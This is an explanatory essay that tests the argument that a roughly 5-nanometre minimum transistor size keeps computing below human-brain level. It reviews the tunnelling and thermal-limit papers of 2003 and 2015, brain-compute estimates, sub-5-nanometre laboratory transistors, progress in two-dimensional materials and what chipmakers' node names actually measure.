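# Whether a 5-nanometre minimum transistor size caps computing power below human-brain level

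## The argument and the terms it uses

A computer processor is a slab of silicon that carries billions of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. For about sixty years manufacturers have made processors more powerful largely by making the switches smaller, and they now measure the smallest parts in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, so the shrinking has to stop somewhere. Some people who doubt that computers will ever match the human brain put the stopping point at about 5 nanometres and rest an argument on it. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

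1. No transistor works below about 5 nanometres.
2. How fast a processor computes depends on how small its transistors are.
3. The human brain computes more than processors at that limit can.
4. So machines stay below the level of the brain.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. The 5-nanometre figure comes from engineers, and most of the rest comes from people arguing about the future of AI, who usually don't mention the figure. Popular writing tends to leave out the reasoning that connects these pieces. *Moore’s Law Is Dead*, a page from the American cable-industry association NCTA, opens with chips that are close to their limit and goes straight on to a brain that computes on a scale "even the most advanced supercomputers cannot hope to match".

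### The switch and the two ways it leaks

The argument concerns the field-effect transistor, or FET. Electrons enter it at the source and leave at the drain. A short strip of semiconductor, the channel, connects the two, and a thin insulating layer separates the channel from the gate above it. The voltage on the gate raises or lowers an energy barrier in the channel. Current flows when the barrier is low, which the circuit registers as a 1, and stops when the barrier is high, which it registers as a 0.

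The 5-nanometre limit applies to the gate length, which is the distance along the channel that the gate controls. This distance is shorter than the whole transistor, and it is not the "5 nm" or "2 nm" in the name of a chip-making generation (a process node).

An electron can get past a raised barrier if it has enough energy to go over the top. The typical energy of electrons' random motion in a warm solid is the thermal energy, k_BT, which is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or roughly 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Some electrons have much more, and the share with enough energy to clear a barrier of height E falls off roughly as e^(−E/k_BT). A barrier ten times as high as the thermal energy therefore still lets through about one electron in 22,000. If the barrier is no higher than the thermal energy, electrons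 cross it easily and the switch turns on and off at random.

An electron can also pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over, which is called quantum tunnelling. Electrons behave partly as waves, and an electron's wave fades gradually inside the barrier. If the barrier is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron is sometimes found there. The probability of tunnelling falls exponentially as the barrier gets thicker, so engineers can ignore tunnelling along the channel of a long transistor but not a very short one.

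The Landauer limit, which often comes up in the same discussions, is the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. It equals k_BT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The formula contains a temperature but no length, so it can't give a minimum transistor size unless the calculation also includes tunnelling. Some sceptics leave transistor size out of their argument. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post, argues directly from the Landauer limit to the energy a very intelligent machine would need. It has to assume that reversible computing is impractical, because reversible computing avoids erasing bits and so in principle escapes the limit.

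### Counting transistors and counting operations

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed this in 1965 for chips made at the lowest price per transistor, and by the mid-1970s he had put the doubling time at about two years. Journalists often describe the law as being about transistor size instead. Popular Science's *Chips Can't Get Much Smaller* (2008), for example, describes transistors that shrink every two years and reports a forecast of only four more years of shrinking. The difference matters here because a manufacturer that can no longer shrink transistors may still be able to fit in more of them, on a larger chip or in several layers.

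Arithmetic speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers whose decimal point can move. The magazine Asterisk gives 2.6 trillion FLOP/s for Apple's M1, a laptop chip, and 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100, an accelerator, which is a chip that does very many simple calculations at once.

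Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so comparing them with computers requires a conversion into FLOP/s. The useful measure is brain-equivalent compute, the FLOP/s that would be enough for the tasks the brain performs. Simulating the brain's cells and chemistry could take far more.

### Where the parts come from

The 5-nanometre figure reached the public in the first days of December 2003, when CNET News reported on a paper in the November issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, "Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling – A Gedanken Model" ("gedanken" as in thought experiment). The press credited the paper to researchers at Intel. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel scientists find wall for Moore’s Law* (2003), a digest of that report, chipmakers would reach a limit at a gate length of 5 nanometres, on chips from a 16-nanometre manufacturing process. The digest thus already gave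 two different nanometre figures, one for the gate length and one for the process. Chipmakers would reach the limit in 2015 if a new process arrived every two years, or in about 2021 if one arrived every three years.

HITB's *Intel scientists find wall for Moore's Law* (2003) reproduces a passage in which Paolo Gargini, Intel's director of technology strategy, says, "This looks like a fundamental limit." In a longer excerpt that a reader posted under Slashdot's *Intel Researchers See Moore's Law Becoming Obsolete* (2003), Gargini compares the barrier to a waterfall across a trail, which walkers go round if they cannot see through the water but push through if it is only a thin mist. He also says that earlier forecasters went wrong by extrapolating from the materials of their day, whereas this result holds whatever the transistor is made of. The article was about chips, and the comparison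 with the brain came from elsewhere. It mentions ways round the limit, including using electrons more efficiently and making chips bigger.

Many of the sceptics set out to answer forecasts by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. He then extended the historical growth of computing power per dollar and found that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his later book, keeps the date but rounds the brain estimate down to 10¹⁶. Kurzweil agreed that transistors would stop shrinking. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, with features a few atoms wide, but did not think this would matter because three-dimensional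 circuits or some other technology would take over.

A sceptic therefore has to show more than that transistors will stop shrinking. In a 2019 article discussed in Slashdot's *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, Eric Holloway argued that Moore's law had driven the growth of AI more than AI technology had. He concluded that AI progress would halt when Moore's law did, and that there was no path to Kurzweil's Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

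Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made a much more detailed attempt in a 2015 blog post. He used the same form of calculation as Kurzweil but disputed both inputs. He put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, some fifty thousand times Kurzweil's figure, and he expected the growth of computing to slow, partly for physical reasons. He wrote that tunnelling would begin to matter in 2016 or 2017, and that from about 2025 a transistor would consist of "not much more than a handful of atoms" and could shrink no further. He gave no 5-nanometre figure. His other reasons for the slowdown were electricity, memory and the links between computers. He did not conclude that computers would never match the brain. His calculation gave 2037, 2053 or 2078 for a supercomputer at the brain's level, depending on the rate of growth, with later dates quite possible.

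About five years later, in a forum comment posted as tim_dettmers, he went further and wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant human-level intelligence, "will be physically impossible with classical computers". His reasons include the size of atoms, the heat that a given area can shed and the speed of light. That comment comes closer to the whole four-step argument than anything else in this literature.

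In 2023, Asterisk published an essay on what the end of Moore's law would do to AI progress, which brought the limit in nanometres more directly into the debate about AI. The essay, which is about training AI rather than about the brain, argues that smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and that once this energy falls to the scale of thermal motion, they flip at random. It takes a minimum gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres from a 2015 paper and expects the industry to reach it by 2030. It then uses this limit to forecast how much computation AI companies can use to train their models, though memory matters more than transistors in that forecast.

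The argument has since moved further from transistor size. Dettmers returned to the physical limits of computing in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). A month later, he debated the computer scientist Dan Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers based his case on the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor, and on the claim that GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators) would not improve much more. Fu answered that users were still not using much of the performance of existing hardware.

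### Where each claim could fail

Sources differ on the claim that no transistor works below about 5 nanometres. Gargini said that the material makes no difference. According to Asterisk's essay, the minimum length depends on the material, and a team at Tsinghua University reports a 0.34-nanometre transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide. Both can be right only if "works" means different things in the two cases, which it may well. A single device can switch well in a laboratory even if a chip with billions of copies would leak or overheat. The claim could also be true but have little effect, if the gates in real processors never get as short as 5 nanometres. It also covers only transistors, not every conceivable switch.

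The claim about speed is vaguely worded. A processor's speed does depend in some way on the size of its transistors, but the argument needs the stronger claim that speed cannot rise much by any other route. Shrinking transistors did once make processors faster. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that halving the space per transistor doubles their number and also lets the circuits run twice as fast, because electrons have less far to travel, quadrupling computing power. Intel (2001) expected transistors with 20-nanometre features to give processors running at nearly 20 gigahertz, or 20 billion cycles a second, by about 2007.

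This confidence rested partly on a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard published in 1974. Under the rule, as Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* explains, smaller transistors need less voltage and current, so the power per unit of area stays constant. The rule broke down below about 65 nanometres, but trouble had begun earlier. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reports that Intel admitted it had hit a "thermal wall" by raising clock speeds and shrinking features to 90 nanometres. If shrinking transistors already no longer reliably made chips faster at 90 nanometres, a 5-nanometre minimum may matter less than the argument supposes, or matter for a different reason.

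Whether the brain computes more than processors at the size limit depends partly on the brain's computing power, which is very uncertain. Kurzweil's and Dettmers's estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands. In the forecasting essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, but gave only an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction, a range of a hundred million to one. They too held that chips are reaching the limits of semiconductor physics, and they expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold within fifteen years. But they concluded only that AGI able to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as humans is very unlikely by 2043. They think AGI is possible, and even likely eventually.

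The three premises are about processors, but the conclusion is about machines, which can contain many processors. So even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that machines will stay below human-brain level. The argument also needs the premise that no collection of processors could match the brain's computing power.

### A transistor, a chip, a machine

The argument is persuasive largely because it runs together three separate conclusions, namely that a transistor's gate cannot be shorter than a certain length, that a chip's computing power is therefore limited, and that this limit is below the level of the human brain. The 2003 paper was about the first, which is a question for physics. A limit on a whole chip also depends on how many transistors fit on it, how many layers it has, how fast the transistors can switch before the chip overheats, and how well its design uses them.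 Gargini could say "fundamental limit" and "bigger chips" in the same interview without contradicting himself, because the first remark was about a transistor and the second was about a chip.

A limit on a whole machine also depends on the number of chips, the links between them, the power supply and the budget. Asterisk's essay calculates the computation used to train an AI model by multiplying the training time, the number of cores (the calculating units in the chips), the peak FLOP/s of each core, and the fraction of the time the cores are busy. Transistor size is only loosely connected to this total. It matters mainly through the peak FLOP/s, though a denser chip can also hold more cores. A company that cannot buy faster chips can buy more of them, but it is an open question how much this reduces the fraction of the time the cores are busy.

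Dettmers saw that his case depended on this, and in the forum comment he responded to the objection that one could "just build more". He answered that signals cannot travel faster than light and that networks between chips scale badly, so past a certain size a bigger cluster does less. In some cases, he said, doubling the number of GPUs had doubled the training time. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* describes and rejects a version of the argument in which the obstacle is cost: transistors stop improving, adding more machines becomes uneconomical, and AI progress through scale ends. If Dettmers is right, more spending cannot remove the obstacle, as it could if the obstacle were only cost.

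## Why a transistor fails near five nanometres

The premise that no transistor works below about 5 nanometres rests mainly on two calculations, published in 2003 and 2015. In the 2003 calculation, tunnelling starts to raise the energy a switch needs at a width of 5 nanometres. In the 2015 calculation, random heat motion starts to cause too many errors at a gate length of 5 nanometres. Neither result rules out a shorter transistor that switches on and off, and several laboratories have built one since 2016.

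### Two wells and a barrier

*Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003) seeks a limit for every switch that works by moving electrons, so its model leaves out almost everything specific to a transistor. The model has two wells, which correspond to the source and the drain, separated by a barrier, which corresponds to the channel. An electron in the left well represents one value of a bit, and an electron in the right well represents the other. While the barrier is up, the electron should stay in its well. If it has an even chance of ending up in the other well despite the barrier, its position carries no information, and the switch has failed.

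Heat determines how low the barrier can be. The chance of getting over it, e^(−E/k_BT), reaches one half when the height E is k_BT ln 2, the Landauer limit. The Heisenberg uncertainty principle determines how close together the wells can be. Nobody can pin down a particle's position more tightly than roughly ħ divided by the uncertainty in its momentum, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For that uncertainty Zhirnov and colleagues used √(2mE), the momentum of a particle with mass m and kinetic energy E. Putting in the lowest usable barrier gives

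x_min = ħ / √(2m k_BT ln 2)

For an electron, with a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, at room temperature, the square root is 7.2 × 10⁻²⁶ and x_min is about 1.5 nanometres. The smallest switch in the 2003 paper is therefore less than a third of the 5-nanometre size reported in the news.

The 5 appears when tunnelling enters the model. For a rectangular barrier of width a, the chance that an electron tunnels through is approximately

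P = e^(−2a√(2mE)/ħ)

The barrier's width affects the probability more than its height or the electron's mass, which are both under the square root. A plausible barrier height for a transistor that is off is 0.5 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt.) Electrons in a crystal respond to a voltage as if they had a different mass, called the effective mass, which in silicon can be as low as 0.19 of a free electron's. With these values, the formula gives a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ at 5 nanometres and 8 × 10⁻⁵ at 3 nanometres, so shortening the barrier by 2 nanometres lets through more than 500 times as many electrons. Heat carries about 4 × 10⁻⁹ of them over the barrier at any width. On these numbers, tunnelling overtakes heat as the main leak at about 6 nanometres, which is a fair physical reason to expect trouble with silicon around that size.

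Zhirnov and colleagues combined the chances of an electron passing over the barrier and tunnelling through it, fixed the total chance of an error at one half, and worked out the barrier height that each width requires. Above 5 nanometres, the minimum energy is practically k_BT ln 2. Below 5 nanometres, they wrote, it "can be considerably larger". Repeating the calculation with a free electron's mass, as in x_min, gives a minimum less than 0.2% above k_BT ln 2 at 5 nanometres, about 2% above it at 3 nanometres, 18% at 1.5 and 40% at 1. The rise is steeper for silicon's lighter electrons, which put the minimum about 7% above k_BT ln 2 at 5 nanometres and increase x_min to 3.3 nanometres. Neither calculation gives a cutoff at 5 nanometres.

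### Heat comes first

The 2003 paper ends with heat, rather than tunnelling, as the limit. A switch at the Landauer limit would flip in about 0.04 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and nearly 5 × 10¹³ of them would fit on a square centimetre. If all flipped at full speed, they would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 watts from the same area of the Sun's surface. In an experiment, water pumped through fine channels in silicon had carried away 790 watts per square centimetre, and Zhirnov and colleagues judged that several hundred was achievable in practice on a flat chip.

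At full density and speed, the switches would produce at least ten thousand times more heat than cooling can remove. If cooling can remove 500 watts, only about one switch in ten thousand can be busy at any moment, or all of them must run ten thousand times slower. Zhirnov and colleagues therefore concluded that density and speed, which had always improved together, would have to be traded against each other. They thought this point was already close. They calculated the power per unit of area for their ideal switches at the density and speed that the industry's roadmap planned for 2016, and the result was very similar to the roadmap's own figure of 93 watts per square centimetre.

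They considered two ways around this limit. Cooling a three-dimensional block could in theory remove as much as 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, but a block produces much more heat inside. Refrigeration lowers k_BT and therefore the barrier, but the refrigerator uses energy too. Even an ideal one running at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, needs about 2.9 joules of work for each joule it removes, which exactly cancels the saving on the thermal part of the barrier. The part that limits tunnelling does not shrink with temperature, so the total energy per bit rises.

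The paper only loosely matches the "wall" in the December 2003 news reports. The press credited it to Intel, but all four of its authors worked at the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium in North Carolina, and only one, George Bourianoff, also worked at Intel. It discusses a 22-nanometre process with 9-nanometre gates. It does not include the 5-nanometre gate on a 16-nanometre chip or the dates of 2015 and 2021, which the reporter may have got from Gargini or from a newer roadmap. Gargini's remark that the material makes no difference is closer to the paper, which says that even entirely different electron devices may not get much beyond the limits of silicon, mainly because of heat. But the remark is wrong for tunnelling, because the formula contains the electron's effective mass, which differs from one material to another.

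### Five electrons on a gate

Asterisk's figure of 4 to 5 nanometres probably comes from *The fundamental downscaling limit of field effect transistors* (Mamaluy and Gao, 2015), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A longer account of the work, *The ultimate downscaling limits of FETs* (Mamaluy, Gao and Tierney, 2014), first sets aside the 1.5-nanometre limit, which holds only for a switch that uses the least possible energy. Thermal errors would swamp a real transistor at that energy. Replacing k_BT ln 2 with a more realistic 100 k_BT in the formula for x_min gives 0.12 nanometres, which is smaller than an atom, so the uncertainty principle puts no practical limit on a transistor's size.

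Mamaluy and colleagues take 100 k_BT, a figure from earlier work on computing and heat, as roughly the least switching energy at which a transistor can run for its whole life without an error. A rough count shows where such a number could come from. Suppose a chip has 10¹¹ transistors and heat has 10¹⁰ chances a second to upset each one. Over ten years that makes about 3 × 10²⁹ chances. If each chance causes an error with probability e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the switching energy, E must be about 68 k_BT to keep the expected number of errors to one, and 100 k_BT leaves a margin.

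A transistor's switching energy is approximately its gate capacitance times the square of the voltage, which equals the charge that moves onto the gate times the voltage. At room temperature 100 k_BT is 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Dividing by a supply of 0.5 volts gives 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the charge of about five electrons. A transistor reaches this limit when its gate is so small that about five electrons can switch it.

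To find the gate length at which that happens, Mamaluy and colleagues wrote a simulator that treats electrons as quantum waves in three dimensions. They ran it on FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped round it, at gate lengths of 6, 5 and 4 nanometres. For each length they adjusted the fin's shape and its doping (the impurities that supply charge) until the device met the roadmap's requirements for fast logic. They then calculated how much charge the gate voltage drew into the device. The switching energy fell as the gate got shorter and crossed 100 k_BT at about 5 nanometres. Extending the roadmap's projections put the crossing at the same length, in about 2030.

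Changing the material hardly helped. Mamaluy and colleagues simulated silicon in three orientations, germanium in two, and gallium arsenide. The material can change the current a great deal, but it changed the gate's capacitance by less than 10%, because capacitance depends mainly on the gate's shape and the insulator. They concluded that no field-effect transistor can get past the limit, including those made from two-dimensional materials (sheets one or a few atoms thick), though they had not simulated any of those. A more efficient transistor would reach the limit sooner. Tunnelling transistors, for example, might run at 0.1 volts instead of 0.5, which would cut the switching energy by a factor of 25.

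They suggested three ways forward. The industry could accept the end of shrinking and cut power with reversible computing, or it could turn to other devices, such as memristors (resistors that remember past currents) and superconducting circuits. The third option, and their favourite, was the single-electron transistor, which lets electrons onto a tiny island one at a time. Its switching energy is roughly the square of the electron's charge divided by the capacitance, so it rises as the device shrinks.

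### What the thermal limit takes for granted

The 2015 limit is a much better argument than the press version of the 2003 one, but it concerns capacitance, which depends on more than gate length. With an insulator as effective as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, a gate needs an area of about 48 square nanometres to hold five electrons at 0.5 volts. The gate could be 5 nanometres long and about 10 wide, or 2 nanometres long and 24 wide. A designer can therefore shorten the gate and keep the switching energy above 100 k_BT by making it wider, for instance with a taller fin. This defeats part of the purpose of shrinking, because the wider gate takes up more space and the energy no longer falls. If all its dimensions shrink together, a transistor does reach the limit at 5 nanometres.

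The calculation also counts only the transistor's own gate. In a working circuit, each transistor has to charge the gates of the transistors after it and the wires that lead to them, and those wires often hold more charge than the gates. This matters because a charge of only five electrons is easily disturbed by heat. Heat makes the voltage on any capacitor fluctuate by about √(k_BT/C), which for this gate is 0.05 volts. If the circuit misreads a signal that strays by half of the 0.5-volt supply, a fluctuation of five standard deviations is enough to cause an error, and its probability is about 3 in 10 million each time. That is far too often for a chip. It is also far more often than the e^(−100) that the switching energy suggests, because a fluctuation needs only an eighth of that energy to cause a misreading. If the wires brought the total capacitance to ten times the gate's, an error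 would take a fluctuation of about sixteen standard deviations, which would practically never occur. A bare 5-nanometre gate may thus be less reliable than Mamaluy and colleagues assume, while the same gate wired into a circuit may be safe.

They also assume that errors go uncorrected. Designers already build error correction into memory, and a chip that could repair its own mistakes might run on less energy. The saving is hard to estimate. If the gate's length and width shrink together and the insulator stays the same, capacitance falls with the square of the length, so halving the required energy would move the crossing only from 5 nanometres to about 3.5. They assume room temperature as well. At 77 kelvin the threshold falls to about a quarter, but refrigeration uses up the energy saved, as it does in the 2003 model.

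Craig Lent, an electrical engineer at the University of Notre Dame, had a more basic objection to the 2003 work. In a 2006 paper, Lent, Liu and Lu disputed both the minimum size and the minimum energy. The argument continued in Zhirnov and Cavin's *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’* (2007), which the journal printed with Lent's reply. On size, Lent pointed out that quantum mechanics lets a designer shrink any two-state system as far as desired, provided the barrier is raised to match. Halving the length takes a barrier four times as high. If 1.5 nanometres were a true minimum, smaller molecules would fall apart at room temperature, and chemists had already made molecular switches below that size. Zhirnov and Cavin answered that x_min was a simple estimate of where tunnelling becomes significant, and that others had refined it, for example with the effective mass.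 Lent's argument is the stronger one. Mamaluy's figure of 0.12 nanometres illustrates it, since a higher barrier allows a smaller switch.

The disagreement about energy is harder to settle. Both sides accept that the barrier between 0 and 1 must be higher than k_BT ln 2. Zhirnov and Cavin argued that a switch must lose about that much as heat each time it changes state, because raising and lowering a barrier means charging and discharging a capacitor through a resistance. Lent replied that a circuit can lower the barrier gently before it moves the electron and so waste as little energy as its designer likes, "perhaps at the cost of speed". Lent compared resistance to friction in a heat engine, which is always present but has no fixed minimum. Lent conceded that switching this gently might be too slow for most uses in ordinary silicon circuits. The processors in the sceptics' argument charge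 their gates abruptly and waste the full energy, so the dispute changes little for them in practice.

### Gates of one nanometre and less

By 2016 experimenters had gone below 5 nanometres. *MoS2 transistors with 1-nanometer gate lengths* (Desai et al., 2016) describes a transistor whose gate was a single carbon nanotube, about 1 nanometre across. The nanotube was covered with 5.8 nanometres of insulating zirconium oxide, and on top of that lay a two-layer flake of molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a two-dimensional semiconductor. A separate voltage on the silicon underneath filled the rest of the flake with electrons, so that only the strip above the nanotube acted as a switch.

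The transistor passed about a million times as much current when on as when off. It also switched sharply. Desai and colleagues found that a change of about 65 millivolts in gate voltage altered the current tenfold, close to the minimum of about 60 that heat imposes on an ordinary transistor at room temperature. Leakage through the gate was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. The gate's control was not perfect, since each extra volt on the drain shifted the gate voltage at which the transistor switched by 0.29 volts. Thicker flakes did much worse. A transistor with 12 nanometres of molybdenum disulfide needed about 170 millivolts for each tenfold change, and one with 31 nanometres would not turn off.

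Molybdenum disulfide leaks less than silicon largely because its electrons have a higher effective mass, about 0.55 of a free electron's against 0.19 in silicon. With the same 0.5-electronvolt barrier, the tunnelling formula gives slightly less leakage through 3 nanometres of molybdenum disulfide than through 5 nanometres of silicon. A more careful calculation by Desai and colleagues put the tunnelling leakage more than a hundred times lower than silicon's. But heavier electrons also carry less current when the transistor is on.

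The gate was 1 nanometre long, but the nanotube's electric field spreads sideways, and in simulations it emptied about 3.9 nanometres of the channel when the transistor was off. When the transistor was on, the length that the gate controlled shrank to about 1 nanometre. In the simple formula, a 1-nanometre barrier in molybdenum disulfide lets through about one electron in 200, and a 3.9-nanometre barrier about one in a billion. So the most famous transistor below the limit still relies on a barrier of nearly 4 nanometres when it is off. It does not contradict the thermal limit either. The flake was wide enough to see through an optical microscope, and the gate voltage changed by volts, so each switching used far more than 100 k_BT of energy.

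In 2022, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing went further, using the 0.34-nanometre-thick edge of a sheet of graphene (a single layer of carbon atoms) as the gate. They buried the graphene in a small step and ran the molybdenum disulfide channel up the side of the step, past the edge. According to the abstract of *Vertical MoS2 transistors with sub-1-nm gate lengths* (2022), reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering, the devices had on/off ratios of up to 102,000 and needed at least 117 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. In simulations, the barrier was 4.54 nanometres long when the device was off.

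These results are weaker than Desai's. At 117 millivolts for each factor of ten, a swing of 0.5 volts changes the current by a factor of 20,000 at most, so reaching 102,000 takes more voltage than a modern logic chip supplies. TechSpot's *Chinese researchers create the world's smallest transistor gate* likewise reports that many of the prototypes needed quite a lot of voltage. However, the researchers grew both the graphene and the molybdenum disulfide as large films and made the transistors on a 2-inch wafer, while Desai's team had to pick up flakes and place them by hand. Tian-Ling Ren, one of the researchers, told journalists that this could be "the last node for Moore's law", since going below the thickness of one atomic layer is almost impossible.

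Other records are for different lengths, so they are easy to misread. *1,000,000 On/Off Ratio in Sub-1 nm Channel Length*, by Do, Duong and colleagues, describes a transistor in which current runs vertically through a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, so the 0.65-nanometre channel length is the thickness of that layer. MANA's *New TEM Technique Creates 2.8nm Transistor* reports that Japanese researchers turned a short stretch of a metallic carbon nanotube into a semiconductor, with the rest of the tube serving as source and drain.

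In February 2026 a team at Peking University announced a memory transistor with a 1-nanometre gate that works at 0.6 volts. It contains a ferroelectric, a material that stays electrically polarised after the voltage is removed. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers create advanced transistor with ultralow power consumption* (2026) correctly describes it as an advance in memory, whereas the headline of a Vietnamese news report, Kenh14's *Giới hạn vật lý 70 năm bị phá vỡ*, announces that a 70-year-old physical limit has been broken. Writing to this kind of memory had usually taken 5 volts or more, while logic chips run at 0.7 volts. The Kenh14 report gives an energy of 0.45 femtojoules per micrometre of width, so a version 10 nanometres wide would use about 1,100 k_BT, some eleven times the thermal threshold. The device takes 1.6 nanoseconds to operate, which is slow for a logic switch.

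### Why a working device is not a technology

"We have not yet packed these transistors onto a chip," Ali Javey, who led the 2016 work, said in EE World's *Smallest. Transistor. Ever*, adding that the team had not made them billions of times over. Desai and colleagues listed obstacles including attaching metal contacts with low resistance, growing good films across a whole wafer, and making gates this small over large areas. The contacts were already a problem in their own device. When they plotted current against drain voltage, the current stayed under 30 microamperes per micrometre of width.

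Making the gates remains difficult. *Scaling, Leakage Current Suppression, and Simulation of Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors* describes gates shorter than 5 nanometres as highly challenging even with electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a beam of electrons and is far too slow for mass production. This is why the record devices use naturally thin structures as gates, such as a nanotube or the edge of a sheet. At least one group has made gates this short with factory equipment. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) cites a conference paper by Smets and colleagues on tungsten disulfide transistors with gates shorter than 5 nanometres, made on the 300-millimetre wafers that chip factories use.

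The best large-scale results with two-dimensional materials so far come from transistors much longer than 5 nanometres. In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, the lithography company ASML and the chipmaker TSMC presented such transistors on a 300-millimetre wafer. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the channels were 28 nanometres long, the distance from one gate to the next was 50 nanometres, 94% of the devices switched correctly, and the on/off ratio was above 100,000. The wafer had both types of transistor that logic circuits need: n-type (molybdenum disulfide), which conducts with electrons, and p-type (tungsten disulfide or diselenide), which conducts with holes, the gaps that missing electrons leave. *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2026) calls the work a crucial step from laboratory to factory.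 However, at a 6% failure rate, a chip with 10 billion transistors would have 600 million faulty ones, and commercial chips need a failure rate many orders of magnitude lower.

Intel (2023) also presented two-dimensional channels as a route to gates shorter than 10 nanometres, and said it had made the first p-type transistor with such a channel on a 300-millimetre wafer. Silicon gates on commercial chips are still longer than 10 nanometres, so these materials would be useful to chipmakers well before gates shrink to 5 nanometres.

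The p-type transistors carry less current than the n-type ones. Peña, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nanoribbon Transistors with Monolayer Transition Metal Dichalcogenides*, cut single layers into ribbons 25 to 30 nanometres wide, with channels about as long. With 1 volt across the device, they measured currents of up to 560 microamperes per micrometre of width in n-type molybdenum disulfide and 420 in n-type tungsten disulfide, but only 130 in p-type tungsten diselenide. They had feared damage at the edges of the ribbons, where etching breaks the crystal, but Anton Persson, one of the lead researchers, said in ETN's *Ruotsalaistutkijat kavensivat transistorikanavan 25 nanometriin* that the team was surprised at how well such narrow channels still worked.

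The insulator is at least as hard a problem. Molybdenum disulfide lacks the unused surface bonds that let an insulating film attach to silicon, so ordinary deposition leaves gaps and defects. With a poor insulator, the gate loses much of the control that a thin channel was supposed to provide. SciTechDaily's *One of the Thinnest Transistor Interfaces Yet Could Reshape Future Chips* describes a transistor from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan and TSMC, in which a very thin buffer layer allowed an insulator equivalent to about 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. In November 2026 another group reported in *Nature* that it had grown a single crystal of titanium dioxide separately and transferred it onto the semiconductor. Kiến Thức's *Vật liệu bán dẫn hai chiều dùng cho transistor xếp chồng* (2026) explains that the resulting transistors switch nearly as sharply as heat allows.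 The group stacked n-type and p-type transistors into simple logic circuits, still at the test stage, that draw less than a trillionth of a watt when idle.

Processors made from two-dimensional materials exist, but they have few transistors. WUJI, a 32-bit molybdenum disulfide processor made in Shanghai, has 5,900, and the previous record for this kind of technology was 115, according to TASS's *В Шанхае запустят производство инновационных чипов из двумерных материалов*. A modern phone chip has billions. In 2025, Indian and American researchers made another computer from two-dimensional materials that ran at 25 kilohertz, according to CNews' *Китай готовит к запуску серийное производство чипов без кремния* (2026). Silicon processors run at several gigahertz, at least a hundred thousand times faster.

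Shanghai Atomic Technology, the company behind WUJI, has already fallen behind schedule. In January 2026 it was reported to be planning full-scale production from June and equivalence to a 5-nanometre silicon process by 2028. In July it opened a pilot line on 8-inch wafers for engineering validation and small batches (Li, 2026, *China launches first 8-inch 2D chip line to bypass EUV limits*), and its target for 5-nanometre equivalence had moved to 2029 (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). Equivalence here refers to process nodes, not gate lengths. The company's goal for 2026 was to match a 90-nanometre silicon process, the generation at which Intel hit its thermal wall in 2004.

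## What "5 nanometres" measures on a real chip

Process names, such as the "5 nm" that Shanghai Atomic Technology hopes to match, used to equal the gate length, according to an article on the chip-industry website SemiWiki. By 2003 gates were shorter than the names suggested, which is why that year's forecast could put 5-nanometre gates on chips from a 16-nanometre process. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this reversed at the 22-nanometre generation, after which the names became smaller and smaller than the transistors' real dimensions.

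Shrinking a transistor's length and width to 0.7 times their former size halves its area, so chipmakers made the number in each generation's name about 0.7 times the last. They continued this sequence through 7, 5, 3 and 2 after the dimensions had stopped shrinking at that rate.

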